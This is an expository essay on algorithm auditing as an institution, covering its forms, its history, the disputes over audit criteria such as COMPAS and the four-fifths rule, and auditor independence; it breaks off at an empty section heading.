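# Algorithm Audits as Institutions: Who Audits, by What Standard and to What Effect

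## What an algorithm audit is, and how audits became an object of study

An algorithm audit assesses a computer system, or the conduct of the organisation behind it, against stated expectations in order to hold someone to account. These systems rank job applicants, match faces to photographs, choose what a social media user sees next or estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists, academics, consultants, accounting firms and companies' own staff all do work called algorithm auditing. Lawmakers have begun to require audits, in New York City for hiring software and in the European Union for the largest online platforms.

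Much of the research has appeared at or around the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a yearly computer science meeting that also draws lawyers and social scientists. Early contributors mostly audited algorithms. From about 2020, a growing number began studying the audits themselves, asking who pays the auditor, who writes the test and what happens after a bad result.

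### The parts of an audit

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, whose explicit or implicit purpose is accountability. An audit in this sense requires an auditor, an auditee (the organisation under audit), a target, criteria, evidence, a report, and an audience that can act on the report.

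The American Civil Liberties Union's (ACLU) 2018 test of Amazon's face recognition software has all the elements of an audit. The ACLU was the auditor, Amazon the auditee and the matching software the target. The criterion was that the software should not match people to strangers' mugshots. The evidence was that it had matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. The ACLU published the result, and its audience included Amazon's police customers and Congress.

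Amazon replied that it recommended a 99% confidence threshold for policing and that the ACLU had used 80%. The ACLU answered that 80% was the default setting and therefore more likely to be used in practice. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021), which describes the exchange, favours testing systems under actual rather than optimal conditions of use. The two sides disagreed about which configuration counted as the product, so more careful measurement would not have settled the dispute.

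Accounts of auditing leave the audience vague more often than any other part. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) borrows a definition from political science, under which an agent is accountable to a forum if the forum can request information, discuss it with the agent and impose sanctions. Kun illustrates this with the Magna Carta of 1215, which allowed 25 elected barons to demand redress from the king of England and use force if none came. Newspaper readers have no such power over a software company, though their anger may prompt a regulator that does to act. An audit gives a forum information, but whether anything follows depends on the forum.

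Some researchers define audits more narrowly. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, describe compliance with *predefined* standards, which leaves little room for an investigator who works out the standard along the way. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes a kind of audit that requires formal access to the system and ends in a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail. The ACLU's test would not qualify. Requiring access is awkward because it gives the auditee a say in who counts as an auditor. The broader definition avoids this problem but covers work of very uneven rigour.

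### Evaluation, impact assessment, certification, inspection

Practitioners often use "audit", "evaluation", "impact assessment" and "assurance" interchangeably, as Bogen (2025) complains in *Assessing AI*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit. Bogen advises looking at an exercise's goal, scope and independence rather than its label. Scope ranges from an open search for possible harms to a check against one metric. Independence depends on whether the developer controls which systems the assessor examines, what questions the assessor may ask and how much of the findings is made public. The advice is sound, but the terms do mark some real differences.

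An evaluation is any measurement of how a system performs, and engineers constantly evaluate their own models. Birhane and colleagues call an evaluation an audit only when someone separate from the engineering team conducts it on a named target for the purpose of accountability. Their survey excluded many academic papers on fairness that had no such target or purpose.

An impact assessment is broader than an audit and usually comes earlier. An organisation uses it to work out whom a system might affect and how. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* points out that most proposals leave the assessment to the organisation itself. The assessment need not end in a verdict.

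Certification confers a status. Under the EU's AI Act, certain high-risk systems need a conformity assessment by a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has designated, before they can carry the CE mark and go on sale. The notified body examines documents and may test the system, much as an auditor would. Verma and colleagues classify its work as an external audit, although a successful assessment gives the developer permission to sell the system.

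Regulators carry out inspections, and they can use legal powers that private auditors lack. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, treats technical auditing as one part of a regulatory inspection, for instance when a regulator wants to know whether a platform's algorithms amplify medical misinformation.

### First, second and third parties

The most common way to classify audits is by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) distinguishes first-party audits by an organisation's own staff, second-party audits by contractors, and third-party audits by independent bodies with no contractual relationship to the developer.

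Twitter had checked its image-cropping algorithm for bias internally, which made the review a first-party audit. In 2020 a user posted pictures of a white and a Black face together and noticed that the automatic preview kept showing the white one. Many others repeated the experiment and got the same result, and Twitter announced that it would review the algorithm again and give users more control over previews.

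O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consulting firm, carried out a second-party audit for HireVue, which sells automated assessments of job applicants. ORCAA reported that it had found no bias but gave no details of the data behind that finding, an omission that Vecchione and colleagues criticize. The ACLU's test of Amazon was a third-party audit.

Each position has a drawback. The researcher Sasha Costanza-Chock said in a Marketplace radio interview, *Algorithms can be biased. Could auditors lend a hand?*, that companies keep their own auditors' findings to themselves and that contractors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements. Third parties publish their findings but have the least access to the system. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) describes the same trade-off in terms of method: outsiders may have to rely on publicly available data, while insiders who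 can read internal documents face doubts about their independence.

Legal usage does not follow this scheme. Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms, platforms hire "independent" auditors. Birhane and colleagues classify these auditors as *internal* because they have a contract with the company they audit. When Facebook settled a case with the US Department of Justice over bias in its advertising, the consulting firm Guidehouse served as "independent third-party reviewer". Under Birhane and colleagues' definition, only an auditor without a client would qualify for that title. Academic usage also varies, since Verma and colleagues count recognised audit firms as *external*. A reader who learns that a system has passed an independent external audit therefore still needs to know who hired the auditor.

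### The audit study

Algorithm auditing grew out of two earlier practices that had little in common besides the word "audit." One is the audit study, a method for detecting discrimination. Vecchione and colleagues, drawing on a history by Frances Cherry and Marc Bendick, trace it to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups worked with researchers to document race relations in their own communities. Civil rights statutes did not yet protect anyone, so the groups relied on information to persuade people. Residents collected much of it, and some groups later met with the businesses they had audited to discuss the findings.

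In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored such tests on a large scale, in partnership with community groups and local researchers. Two testers, one Black and one white, approach the same agent about a home. The organisers match them in age, appearance and background story and train them to answer questions alike. If the agent treats them differently, race is the only remaining explanation. Repeating the comparison with many agents gives an estimate of how common discrimination is, and the estimates from these tests influenced federal policy.

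Human testers are expensive, and no two are identical, so social scientists moved to correspondence studies, which use written applications from fictitious people. In a famous study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent four résumés in response to each of more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements, varying the names to signal race. Résumés with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

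In this adversarial method, an outsider conducts the audit without the auditee's knowledge or consent. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) acknowledge in *Auditing Algorithms* that audit studies waste innocent people's time and set out to show that some participants are behaving immorally or even illegally. Scholars have tolerated these ethical problems because the evidence is so important. The designs tend to be simple, using coin tosses and simple percentages, because the results may be presented to a judge.

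Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying the method to internet platforms. They opened with the example of SABRE, a flight reservation system built by American Airlines, which listed the airline's own flights first even when they were longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The airline's president told Congress that it had built the system to give its own flights preferential display. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board responded with a rule that let anyone request the ranking criteria and the weight given to each.

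Sandvig and colleagues set out five designs, each with its own weakness. In a code audit, the researcher reads the algorithm itself, but companies guard their code, and even experts often cannot predict what a program will do until they run it on real data. In a noninvasive user audit, volunteers report what the platform showed them, so the researcher has to rely on unreliable memories and has no experimental control. A scraping audit sends the platform repeated automated queries. In a sock puppet audit, the design closest to using matched testers, programs pose as users who differ in one trait. Scraping and sock puppet audits both risked breaching the platforms' terms of service and, as lawyers read it at the time, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking law. Sandvig and colleagues preferred the crowdsourced audit, in which paid people do what the sock puppets would have done.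 They understood this to be lawful and the automated version not, a distinction they thought absurd.

The older housing audits estimated how landlords in general behave, and no single landlord mattered. An audit of Google's search engine investigates Google itself, which has up to 98% of the search market in some countries, rather than a sample of companies. It is closer to investigative reporting or a prosecutor's inquiry than to a survey, and Sandvig and colleagues expected organised corporate opposition, "particularly so from the guilty".

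### The financial audit

Unlike the housing tester, who had to work in secret, the accountant needs the cooperation of the company under audit. The company hires the auditor and opens its books, and accounting standards exist before the work begins. The auditor produces a signed opinion, which investors and regulators rely on because they cannot check the accounts themselves. Accountants also need a profession with its own rules to make their cooperation with the company respectable.

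The most influential critic of this model is Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), Power described an "explosion" of auditing in the United Kingdom and North America since the early 1980s, as medical, environmental, teaching and value-for-money audits joined the financial kind. Power attributed this growth more to political demand for accountability than to proof that audits work. Auditors rarely inspect the work itself and mostly check the organisation's own system for controlling it. Organisations therefore build records and procedures for auditors to check, which Power called "making things auditable". The accounting scholar Brian Pentland, quoted by Verma and colleagues, wrote that auditing turns untrustworthy material into "a form that auditors and the public can be comfortable with". This comfort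 is hard to falsify, and when an audit fails to catch a scandal, the usual response is to demand more auditing.

Maltby, in *There is no such thing as audit society*, acknowledged the extraordinary success of Power's ideas but rejected the central one in the title. Power's *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024) lists three weaknesses that critics had found: the evidence was mostly British, the argument sampled on the dependent variable by collecting places where auditing had spread and neglecting those where it had not, and it offered no mechanism to explain why the effects persist. Power has since proposed a mechanism, a model of how audit trails shape the organisations that keep them. For algorithm audits, Power's thesis is best treated as a testable prediction that an audit requirement will produce paperwork and reassurance more reliably than it improves systems.

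### From auditing algorithms to studying audits

By the late 2010s outsiders had audited face recognition, criminal risk scores and advertising systems, nearly always after release, when any harm had already reached the public. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) argued that companies should audit their own systems before launch. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. The paper, presented in January 2020 at the conference soon renamed FAccT, drew on auditing in finance, aerospace and medical devices, where auditors can demand documents as well as observe outputs.

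Their framework, SMACTR, has five stages. In *scoping*, the auditors review the system's intended use and write a social impact assessment. In *mapping*, they identify who built what, interview those people, and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways a design could go wrong. In *artifact collection*, they gather the documents that the engineers should have produced, such as a "model card" on the system's performance and a "datasheet" on its training data. In *testing*, they try to make the system fail and rate each risk by likelihood and severity. In *reflection*, they compare the results with the company's declared principles and either agree on a plan of repairs with the engineers or advise against launch.

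Raji and colleagues illustrated the audit procedure with two clients of an imaginary consultancy. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The audit shows that the booth may not work for people with autism or people from cultures with other norms of smiling, and that nearly 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under. These problems are easy to remedy with better data and a way to switch the function off. The other client wants a tool to screen for child abuse, where a false alarm can break up a family and a missed case can lead to a child's death. The audit of that tool may lead to its cancellation. Because both cases are invented, they don't show that a real company would accept a finding that required it to cancel a product.

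The framework also leaves the hardest choices to the company being audited, since the criteria come from the company's own principles. Raji and colleagues ask how close to equal a classifier's performance across groups must be, but they have no general answer. They concede that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and that an audit can become reputation management, which later writers called audit-washing.

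Raji and colleagues drew on regulated industry, and a year later Vecchione and colleagues went back to the audit study. Sandvig and colleagues had traced its origin to government economists in the 1970s. Vecchione and colleagues started three decades earlier, with communities investigating their own treatment, and in that history the later gains in rigour look partly like losses. Correspondence studies did not need local testers, so partnerships with communities declined. Many researchers stopped sending both applications of a pair to the same employer, which made the statistics more efficient but meant that the studies could not show that a particular employer had discriminated. Cherry and Bendick called this "villainy without villains". The studies also came to cover less of the hiring process. In one review of more than 100 audit studies of hiring, only 13 followed applicants as far as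 a job offer.

Algorithm auditors avoid one of these losses, since they usually examine a system with a known owner. But most hiring algorithms take no direct input for race or gender, so auditors cannot vary either one while holding everything else constant, as the housing testers could. They instead compare outcomes or error rates across groups, and those figures depend on whose data they use. A system that treats two groups alike in the training data may not do so among next year's applicants. This is why ORCAA's report on HireVue drew the complaint that, without a description of the data, nobody can say what "no bias" meant.

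Vecchione and colleagues wanted communities to take part in audits again, though their own examples show that this can make audits less rigorous. In 2019 the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple's credit card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit. Others reported the same, and New York's financial regulator opened an investigation, which eventually cleared Apple. The complaint led to official action, which many careful studies never do, but it had no sampling or controls.

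From 2022 the audit system itself became a regular subject of research. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit arrangements in finance, environmental protection and health, found that they differ greatly in design, and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make anyone accountable. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 and put those about auditing as a practice in a separate category, "meta-commentary". Among the audits of particular products, models and algorithms, 32.5% of abstracts mention bias in some form and 14% mention accountability. Among the meta-commentary abstracts, 28.1% mention accountability. Words in abstracts are a crude measure of what researchers care about, but the pattern fits the review's main finding that only some audits lead to the accountability they were meant to serve. Inioluwa Deborah Raji co-wrote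 the 2020 framework and both of these later papers, so their agreement partly reflects the views of one group of researchers.

This newer work addresses five questions. The first is who decides what counts as failure, which the 2020 framework left to the company. The second is whether the auditor is independent, which depends on who chooses and pays the auditor and whether the auditor can publish an unwelcome result. The third is what the auditor has access to, because that determines what the auditor can find. The ACLU could test only the commercial product, so it could find much less than a contractor with the training data. The fourth is what consequences an audit has, since a report binds nobody unless some forum can demand a response to it. The fifth is who oversees the auditors. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations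 that carry out AI audits or do closely related work, and warned that without widely used standards an outsider can hardly verify a company's claim to have passed an audit.

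## Audit criteria: how technical choices settle political questions

The internal audit framework that Raji and colleagues published in 2020 let a company judge its systems by its own principles. Many critics of that arrangement go further and argue that setting audit criteria is a political act, whoever does it. They reason that an audit needs criteria, that facts about the system do not determine those criteria, and that different criteria favour different parties. They conclude that whoever sets the criteria makes a political choice that helps some people at the expense of others who have grounds to object.

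### Testing the premises

An investigator can start by describing what a system does without any criteria for judging it. But anyone who calls an error rate too high needs criteria, and so does an auditor who passes or fails a system.

The best-known test of the second premise is the dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether a criminal defendant will be arrested and charged again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the software wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, *Making Algorithms Public*, 2024). The developer, Northpointe, replied that this was the wrong statistic and that its scores had "predictive parity", meaning a given score implied a similar chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race.

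A hypothetical example shows how both sides could be right about the figures. A tool scores 1,000 people in each of two groups. In the first group it flags 500 people, and the police later rearrest 500. In the second it flags 250, and the police rearrest 250. In each group 80% of the flags prove correct, so the tool is fair by Northpointe's criterion. But it has wrongly flagged 100 of the 500 people in the first group who were never rearrested (20%), compared with 50 of 750 in the second (about 7%), so it is biased by ProPublica's criterion. Computer scientists have proved that when rearrest rates differ between groups, no imperfect tool can satisfy all such criteria at once.

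The choice of criterion depends partly on whether arrest records measure crime or policing, and on who should bear the harm from mistakes, so more data would not settle it.

Sometimes people agree so widely on a criterion that it seems to come from the facts. In the 2018 Gender Shades audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, and found them least accurate on darker-skinned women. Nobody defended unequal accuracy. Microsoft and IBM accepted the results, and a follow-up two years later found no significant differences in the systems first tested. But agreement on how well the software should work did not settle whether police should have it. Opponents of police surveillance objected that more accurate face recognition might do more harm in the minority neighbourhoods where police use it most.

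The third premise applies only when plausible criteria give different verdicts, as they did for COMPAS. If a system fails all of them, choosing one over another favours nobody.

Someone who accepts this conclusion could still play down its importance in two ways. They could argue that legislatures and professional bodies can make the choice openly, as they make many other political choices. They could also argue that outsiders can at least check whether an auditor has applied a narrow criterion correctly. American employment law provides a criterion that was chosen openly and can be checked.

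### The four-fifths rule

A group's *selection rate* is the number of its members selected divided by the number who applied. Its *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If an employer selects 10% of men and 8% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.80.

Federal agencies adopted guidelines on hiring tests in August 1978, according to *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification* by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on job discrimination. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The EEOC called this a rule of thumb and said it was not a legal definition of discrimination.

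The four-fifths rule is public and anyone with four numbers can apply it, but it is crude. An employer that selects three of four men and two of four women has a ratio of 0.67, and selecting one more woman would raise it to 1. An employer that selects 99% of men and 95% of women passes easily with a ratio of 0.96, although it rejects women five times as often as men. An auditor can guard against the first problem with a test of statistical significance. How the auditor judges the second depends on whether they think selections or rejections matter more.

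### Whose applicants count together

Even a fixed formula leaves open which applicants go into it. Suppose two employers use the same screening software:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Employer 2 | 200 of 400 (50%) | 210 of 400 (52.5%) | 0.95 |
| Both, pooled | 250 of 500 (50%) | 240 of 500 (48%) | 0.96 |

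Employer 1's ratio of 0.60 fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin. When the auditor pools the two employers' data, the disparity almost disappears, because Employer 2 has four times as many applicants and slightly favours women. Both ratios are calculated correctly, but the pooled one describes the vendor's product across its customers, while Employer 1's describes what happened to the women who applied there. The vendor and Employer 1 have an obvious reason to prefer the pooled figure, and auditors have published pooled figures under New York City's hiring law.

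Always separating the employers would not be neutral either, because pooling can reveal a disparity as well as hide one. Suppose one employer has 400 male and 100 female applicants and selects half of each group, while another has 100 male and 400 female applicants and selects a tenth of each. Neither discriminates by this measure. The pooled selection rates, however, are 42% for men and 18% for women, a ratio of 0.43, and someone studying women's chances in the whole labour market would want that figure. The right unit of analysis depends on whom the audit is meant to hold to account.

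The unit of analysis also determines how much of the surrounding organisation the auditor examines. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from two statisticians who found it hard to make a biased coin for their students, because people usually cheat by how they toss it. An audit of the coin would find nothing wrong, though an audit of the toss might reveal the cheating. Neither would show whether a coin toss was a fair way to decide the matter.

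### Groups, thresholds, baselines and purposes

The choice of *protected groups* can hide a disparity, just as pooling can. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants in each of four groups and selects 50 white men, 60 white women, 60 Black men and 40 Black women. The ratio is 0.91 both for women against men and for Black applicants against white applicants. Black women have a ratio of 0.67 against the most selected groups, but an auditor who tests race and sex separately will not see it.

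The choice of which groups to compare mattered in the 2021 audit of Pymetrics, which screens job applicants with computer games. A client's best employees play the games, and the software looks for applicants who play similarly. A team led by the computer scientist Christo Wilson read the source code, checked that the company's internal bias test worked and concluded that the system passed. The team did not test combinations of race and sex, arguing that regulators did not recognise them and that enforcing the four-fifths rule on them could mean choosing a less accurate model. Geiger and colleagues object that New York City, San Francisco and Canada, among others, explicitly prohibit discrimination based on such combinations, and that the EEOC's own guidance treats the apparent exclusion of a subgroup as a possible sign of discrimination.

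A *threshold* sets the value at which a measurement counts as a pass or a fail. The applicants' data give no reason to choose 0.80 rather than 0.75 or 0.90. Even thresholds based on science can be wrong. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) cites levels of lead exposure that regulators once considered permissible and researchers later linked to cognitive and behavioural harm in children.

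The *baseline* is whatever the auditor compares the system with. The impact ratio compares one group with another, while an environmental impact assessment compares the pollution expected with and without a project. Suppose a firm's human recruiters produced an impact ratio of 0.50 and new software raises it to 0.70. The software improves on the recruiters but still fails the four-fifths rule. A regulator that bans it might send applicants back to a process that treats them worse.

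The most important choice may be whether the auditor can question the system's purpose. Wilson's team said explicitly that it was not commenting on whether the games were a rational or ethical way to judge applicants. Narayanan (2025) raises the same problem for COMPAS in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity, the courts would still have been using a prediction to decide whether to jail people for crimes they had not committed. People disagree about whether that is just, and comparing error rates between races cannot resolve the disagreement.

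### Writing the criteria down in advance

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* makes the strongest case for fixed criteria. It proposes a "criterion audit", modelled on financial auditing, to provide assurance, which is a professional opinion, at a stated level of confidence, that a claim meets given criteria. The criteria are public and come from a law or another agreed standard. An auditor must be able to observe or verify each one well enough to reach an unambiguous opinion. The auditor publishes the overall outcome and which criteria the system met, so readers can see what "passed" means and compare different auditors' work.

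The framework applies this method to New York's hiring law with 14 criteria, eight on the analysis of disparate impact and three each on governance and risk assessment. The company under audit usually runs the tests itself and submits the evidence. The auditor reviews the evidence and checks that it is genuine, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation. The authors argue that auditors who ran the tests themselves would lack the distance to judge them.

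The method exposes many of the choices described above because the company must define the tool, describe its data, name the demographic categories and justify what it counts as a positive outcome. Counting interviews, for example, can give a different impact ratio from counting job offers. Findings in one section of the audit can also affect another. In one of the paper's examples, a risk assessment finds that recruiters mostly contact candidates who appear on the first page of results. The auditor should then ask whether the metric accounts for page position, since a tool can "select" candidates whom no recruiter sees.

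This is better than an audit whose choices stay hidden, but the framework is still an example of auditors settling political questions through technical choices. New York's law requires only the disparate impact analysis. The authors, rather than the city council, decided to add the governance and risk criteria. They had good reasons, as they thought the analysis unreliable without them. But all of them work for BABL AI, a for-profit company that sells audits based on the framework. They acknowledge that companies may gain control over how standards are written, and that an overly restrictive law can reduce the audit to a checklist.

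### A standard that the laboratories could already meet

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, April 2026) examines what happens when a professional body writes the criteria. It looks at software that American crime laboratories use to interpret DNA samples, often mixtures from several people. An analyst enters the sample, a suspect's profile and an estimate of how many people contributed. The software produces a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two hypotheses explain the sample, for instance that it came from the suspect and two strangers, or from three strangers. The makers of STRmix, the leading program, say it had been used in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide by March 2025.

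Before using such software, a laboratory must test it in a validation study, which Jin and colleagues treat as an audit. The study should establish which kinds of sample the software can analyse reliably. Federal courts have excluded results from samples outside the range that a laboratory had validated. The standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published the standard for these studies, ASB 018, in 2020. At least one court has treated compliance with it as a reason to admit the evidence.

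The researchers analysed the five reports they found in a public repository, all on STRmix. Two came from New York City's medical examiner and one each from Colorado, Palm Beach County and Maryland. They listed everything that the standard says a laboratory "shall" do and read each requirement as permissively as its wording allowed. On that reading, all five audits could count as compliant. The researchers then inferred the standard's goals from its text and official factsheet, and compared them with what the laboratories had reported. They found gaps at all five stages of the audit:

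- **Scope.** The standard treats the analyst's input as part of what needs evaluating. Palm Beach and Maryland nevertheless tested the software with the true number of contributors, which an analyst on a real case does not know. In one of the New York audits, analysts underestimated that number in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and some of the software's misses followed from this.
- **Expectations.** The standard defines validation in terms of "predetermined specifications", but the reports often gave none. They said that results for true contributors should be "high". In Maryland's tests false positives reached 1.3% and false negatives 16%, and the laboratory concluded that the software had performed as expected.
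- **Testing.** The standard allows laboratories to test accuracy on simple two-person mixtures, yet every laboratory used only single-person samples, which are among the easiest. To see whether repeated runs gave consistent results, Maryland used one four-person sample and New York's later audit used eight mixtures. None of the reports explained why its samples were sufficient.
- **Judgement.** No laboratory called an observed failure unacceptable or used failures to rule out a type of sample. One New York report said that trained analysts would recognise certain errors, though the audit had not tested whether they could.
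- **Reporting.** Laboratories described their samples in vague terms such as "varying". One New York report said that people who had not contributed to a sample received very low ratios or zero, while its own plots showed several false positives.

Jin and colleagues trace these gaps to how the standard is written. Laboratories must "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong contributor count, which requires almost nothing of them. The standard covers accuracy and user input in separate clauses, so a laboratory can satisfy both without measuring how input errors affect accuracy. It also mentions determining the software's limitations but never requires the laboratory to state them.

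The study shows what the standard permits, but not how often laboratories take advantage of it. The researchers deliberately chose the most lenient reading, and an accreditor might be stricter. The five reports are a small, self-selected share of the roughly 100 that probably exist in the United States. Two of the authors frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases that involve this software. Three of the five reports predate the standard, and only Maryland's is presented as following it, so the standard cannot have caused most of the practices. But this timing supports the most worrying finding, that laboratories could comply without changing what they already did.

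The results are stronger evidence against vague criteria than against fixed ones. ASB 018 would fail the test in *A Framework for Assurance Audits*, because an auditor cannot verify that someone has "considered" a problem. The results also weaken the argument that a professional body can make the choice openly. The board's rules call for openness, balance and consensus, yet it still produced a text that suited its users. Jin and colleagues recommend bringing in others, especially defence lawyers, whose clients are harmed by false matches. They also suggest that the standard could be specific without setting an acceptable error rate itself, by requiring each laboratory to state one that its results could fail to meet.

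### What the criteria measure

A precise criterion can still measure the wrong thing. Metcalf and colleagues distinguish harms, which happen to people in particular circumstances, from "impacts", the standardised measures that organisations use in their place. For example, an environmental assessment may report changes in water quality but not the illness or ruined crops that may follow, even though these harms are the reason for measuring water quality.

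Metcalf and colleagues give two examples. In 2018 the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility assessed Facebook's effect on human rights in Myanmar, where critics accused the company of playing a key role in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The report followed United Nations guidelines and listed effects on abstract rights such as security, privacy and free expression, but they say it never mentioned the refugee crisis.

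The other example is a tool that helps screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. It predicts whether someone will report the child again and whether the authorities will place the child in foster care. Both are responses to suspected abuse, and they can happen when no abuse has occurred. If agencies watch poor families more closely, the tool may predict these responses accurately but misjudge which children are at risk of abuse.

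Narayanan makes a similar complaint about hiring. Vendors advertise that their screening software has passed a bias audit, but he knows of none that has allowed an independent audit of *validity*, meaning whether the software predicts job performance. Journalists who tested one video-interview product found that the same candidate scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. A tool that scored everyone at random would tend to pass a bias audit. It would still demean applicants by making them perform for a machine, Narayanan argues, and employers mostly use such tools for low-paid jobs in shops and call centres. Fairness statistics cannot detect that concentration in low-paid work because they compare people within one system.

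Narayanan concludes that asking whether an algorithm is fair is a category error, because fairness belongs to the institution that makes the decisions and the algorithm is only one part of it. When Kentucky introduced a risk score for defendants awaiting trial, white defendants benefited more than Black ones, although the score was no more biased than the judges. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban ones, and within a county the two groups gained about equally. An audit of the score alone would have missed this difference in how judges responded to it.

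The examples support the full claim less well than a weaker one, that these audits would have been better with wider criteria. That is no reason to give up on criteria. An auditor can test validity against a written criterion, and could compare bail decisions by county, although even wider criteria cannot settle how many people a county should jail before trial. Narayanan also credits outside pressure over discrimination with some successes, including changes to Facebook's advertising system, and concedes that it is hard to test whether small repairs delay deeper reform.

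### Who should choose

Metcalf and colleagues doubt that any single body can choose well what to measure. Regulators lack the technical knowledge and the contact with affected communities to know whether their list of impacts is adequate. Companies tend to define compliance as what they already do. (European platform law nonetheless lets the audited platform propose some of the criteria.) Outside investigators can uncover unexpected harms but cannot see the system's design or order changes. Metcalf and colleagues also describe an "assessor's regress", in which the only way to learn whether an assessment has found all the harms is to assess again. The process ends only when a body with recognised authority accepts the result. They therefore want regulators, companies, independent investigators and affected people to agree on what to measure. *Taking Algorithms to Courts* (2023), a later paper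 by some of the same researchers, adds that the public should have standing to challenge both a company's documents and the official judgement on them.

Geiger and colleagues doubt that the question should be settled at all. Borrowing terms from the sociologist Bruno Latour, they distinguish audits that treat fairness as a "matter of fact" from audits that treat it as a "matter of concern." The first kind applies a general standard and expects critics to drop their objections once a system passes. The second lets people keep contesting both the answer and the question wherever an institution uses the system.

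Their example is ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that alerts police to sounds like gunfire. The company publicly claimed 97% accuracy. A legal centre used public records to examine 21 months of police responses to ShotSpotter alerts and found that 86% ended with no reported crime. A report commissioned by the company countered that a missing record did not prove there had been no gunshot. But residents wanted to know whether the alerts brought more police into neighbourhoods that already had too many, which a better measure of accuracy would not have shown.

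Local negotiation suits a dispute like this one, where a city can decide whether to keep the contract. It suits hiring software less well, because thousands of employers may use the same product and applicants have no meeting to attend. It also favours people with the time and skill to take part. Geiger and colleagues propose judging an audit by whether it builds the public's capacity to hold institutions to account, but this standard is very easy to meet. They credit all four audits they discuss with at least partial success, including the audit of COMPAS, which courts still use widely, and the attempt to audit ShotSpotter, which the company blocked.

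People may also never reach a consensus. In 2016 reporters found that white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in the neighbourhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan thinks democratic politics, including public debate as well as elections, should decide how far a retailer should go to offset a history of segregation. Scholars can devise a fairness metric to justify almost any answer, but the public will resist an answer it does not accept. Narayanan adds that redistribution is unpopular in the United States. Voters choosing a criterion openly might therefore pick one that does less for disadvantaged groups than one experts chose quietly, and advocates of a stricter criterion would first have to change public opinion.

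## Auditor independence: who chooses and pays the auditor

Even clear criteria are of little use if the auditor has a reason to report a pass. An auditor is independent to the extent that no financial, organisational or personal tie could influence the scope of the audit, its findings or their publication. Independence depends on at least six things: who selects the auditor, who pays, who sets the scope, who controls publication, what other business the auditor has with the auditee, and where the auditor's staff work before and after. An auditor can be independent in one of these respects and not in another. A university researcher may be free to publish everything but have agreed not to ask certain questions. A state inspector takes no fee from a factory but may hope to work there one day.

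Under typical arrangements, five kinds of auditor have roughly these degrees of independence:

| | In-house team | Paid firm | Academic partner | Journalist | State inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Low (auditee) | Low (auditee) | Medium (mutual agreement) | High (newsroom) | High (state) |
| Payment | Low (salary) | Low (fee) | Medium (university, grants, sometimes auditee) | High (newsroom) | High (state) |
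| Scope | Low (auditee) | Low (client's contract) | Medium (negotiated) | High (journalist) | High (law and agency) |
| Publication | Low (auditee) | Low (client) | Medium (depends on contract) | High (newsroom) | Medium (agency) |
| Other business | Low (whole livelihood) | Low (often sells other services) | Medium (research funds, data) | Medium (publisher may sell advertising) | High (normally none) |
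| Staff movement | Low (employees) | Medium (shared labour market) | Medium (students join industry) | High (rare) | Medium (inspectors join industry) |

Journalists rate highest on independence and in-house teams lowest, although in-house teams usually have the most access to the system and journalists the least. In-house auditors can also lose their jobs over an unwelcome finding. For example, Raji and colleagues say that Google blocked its own AI researchers from publishing a critique of large language models and dismissed them.

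### Evidence from other industries

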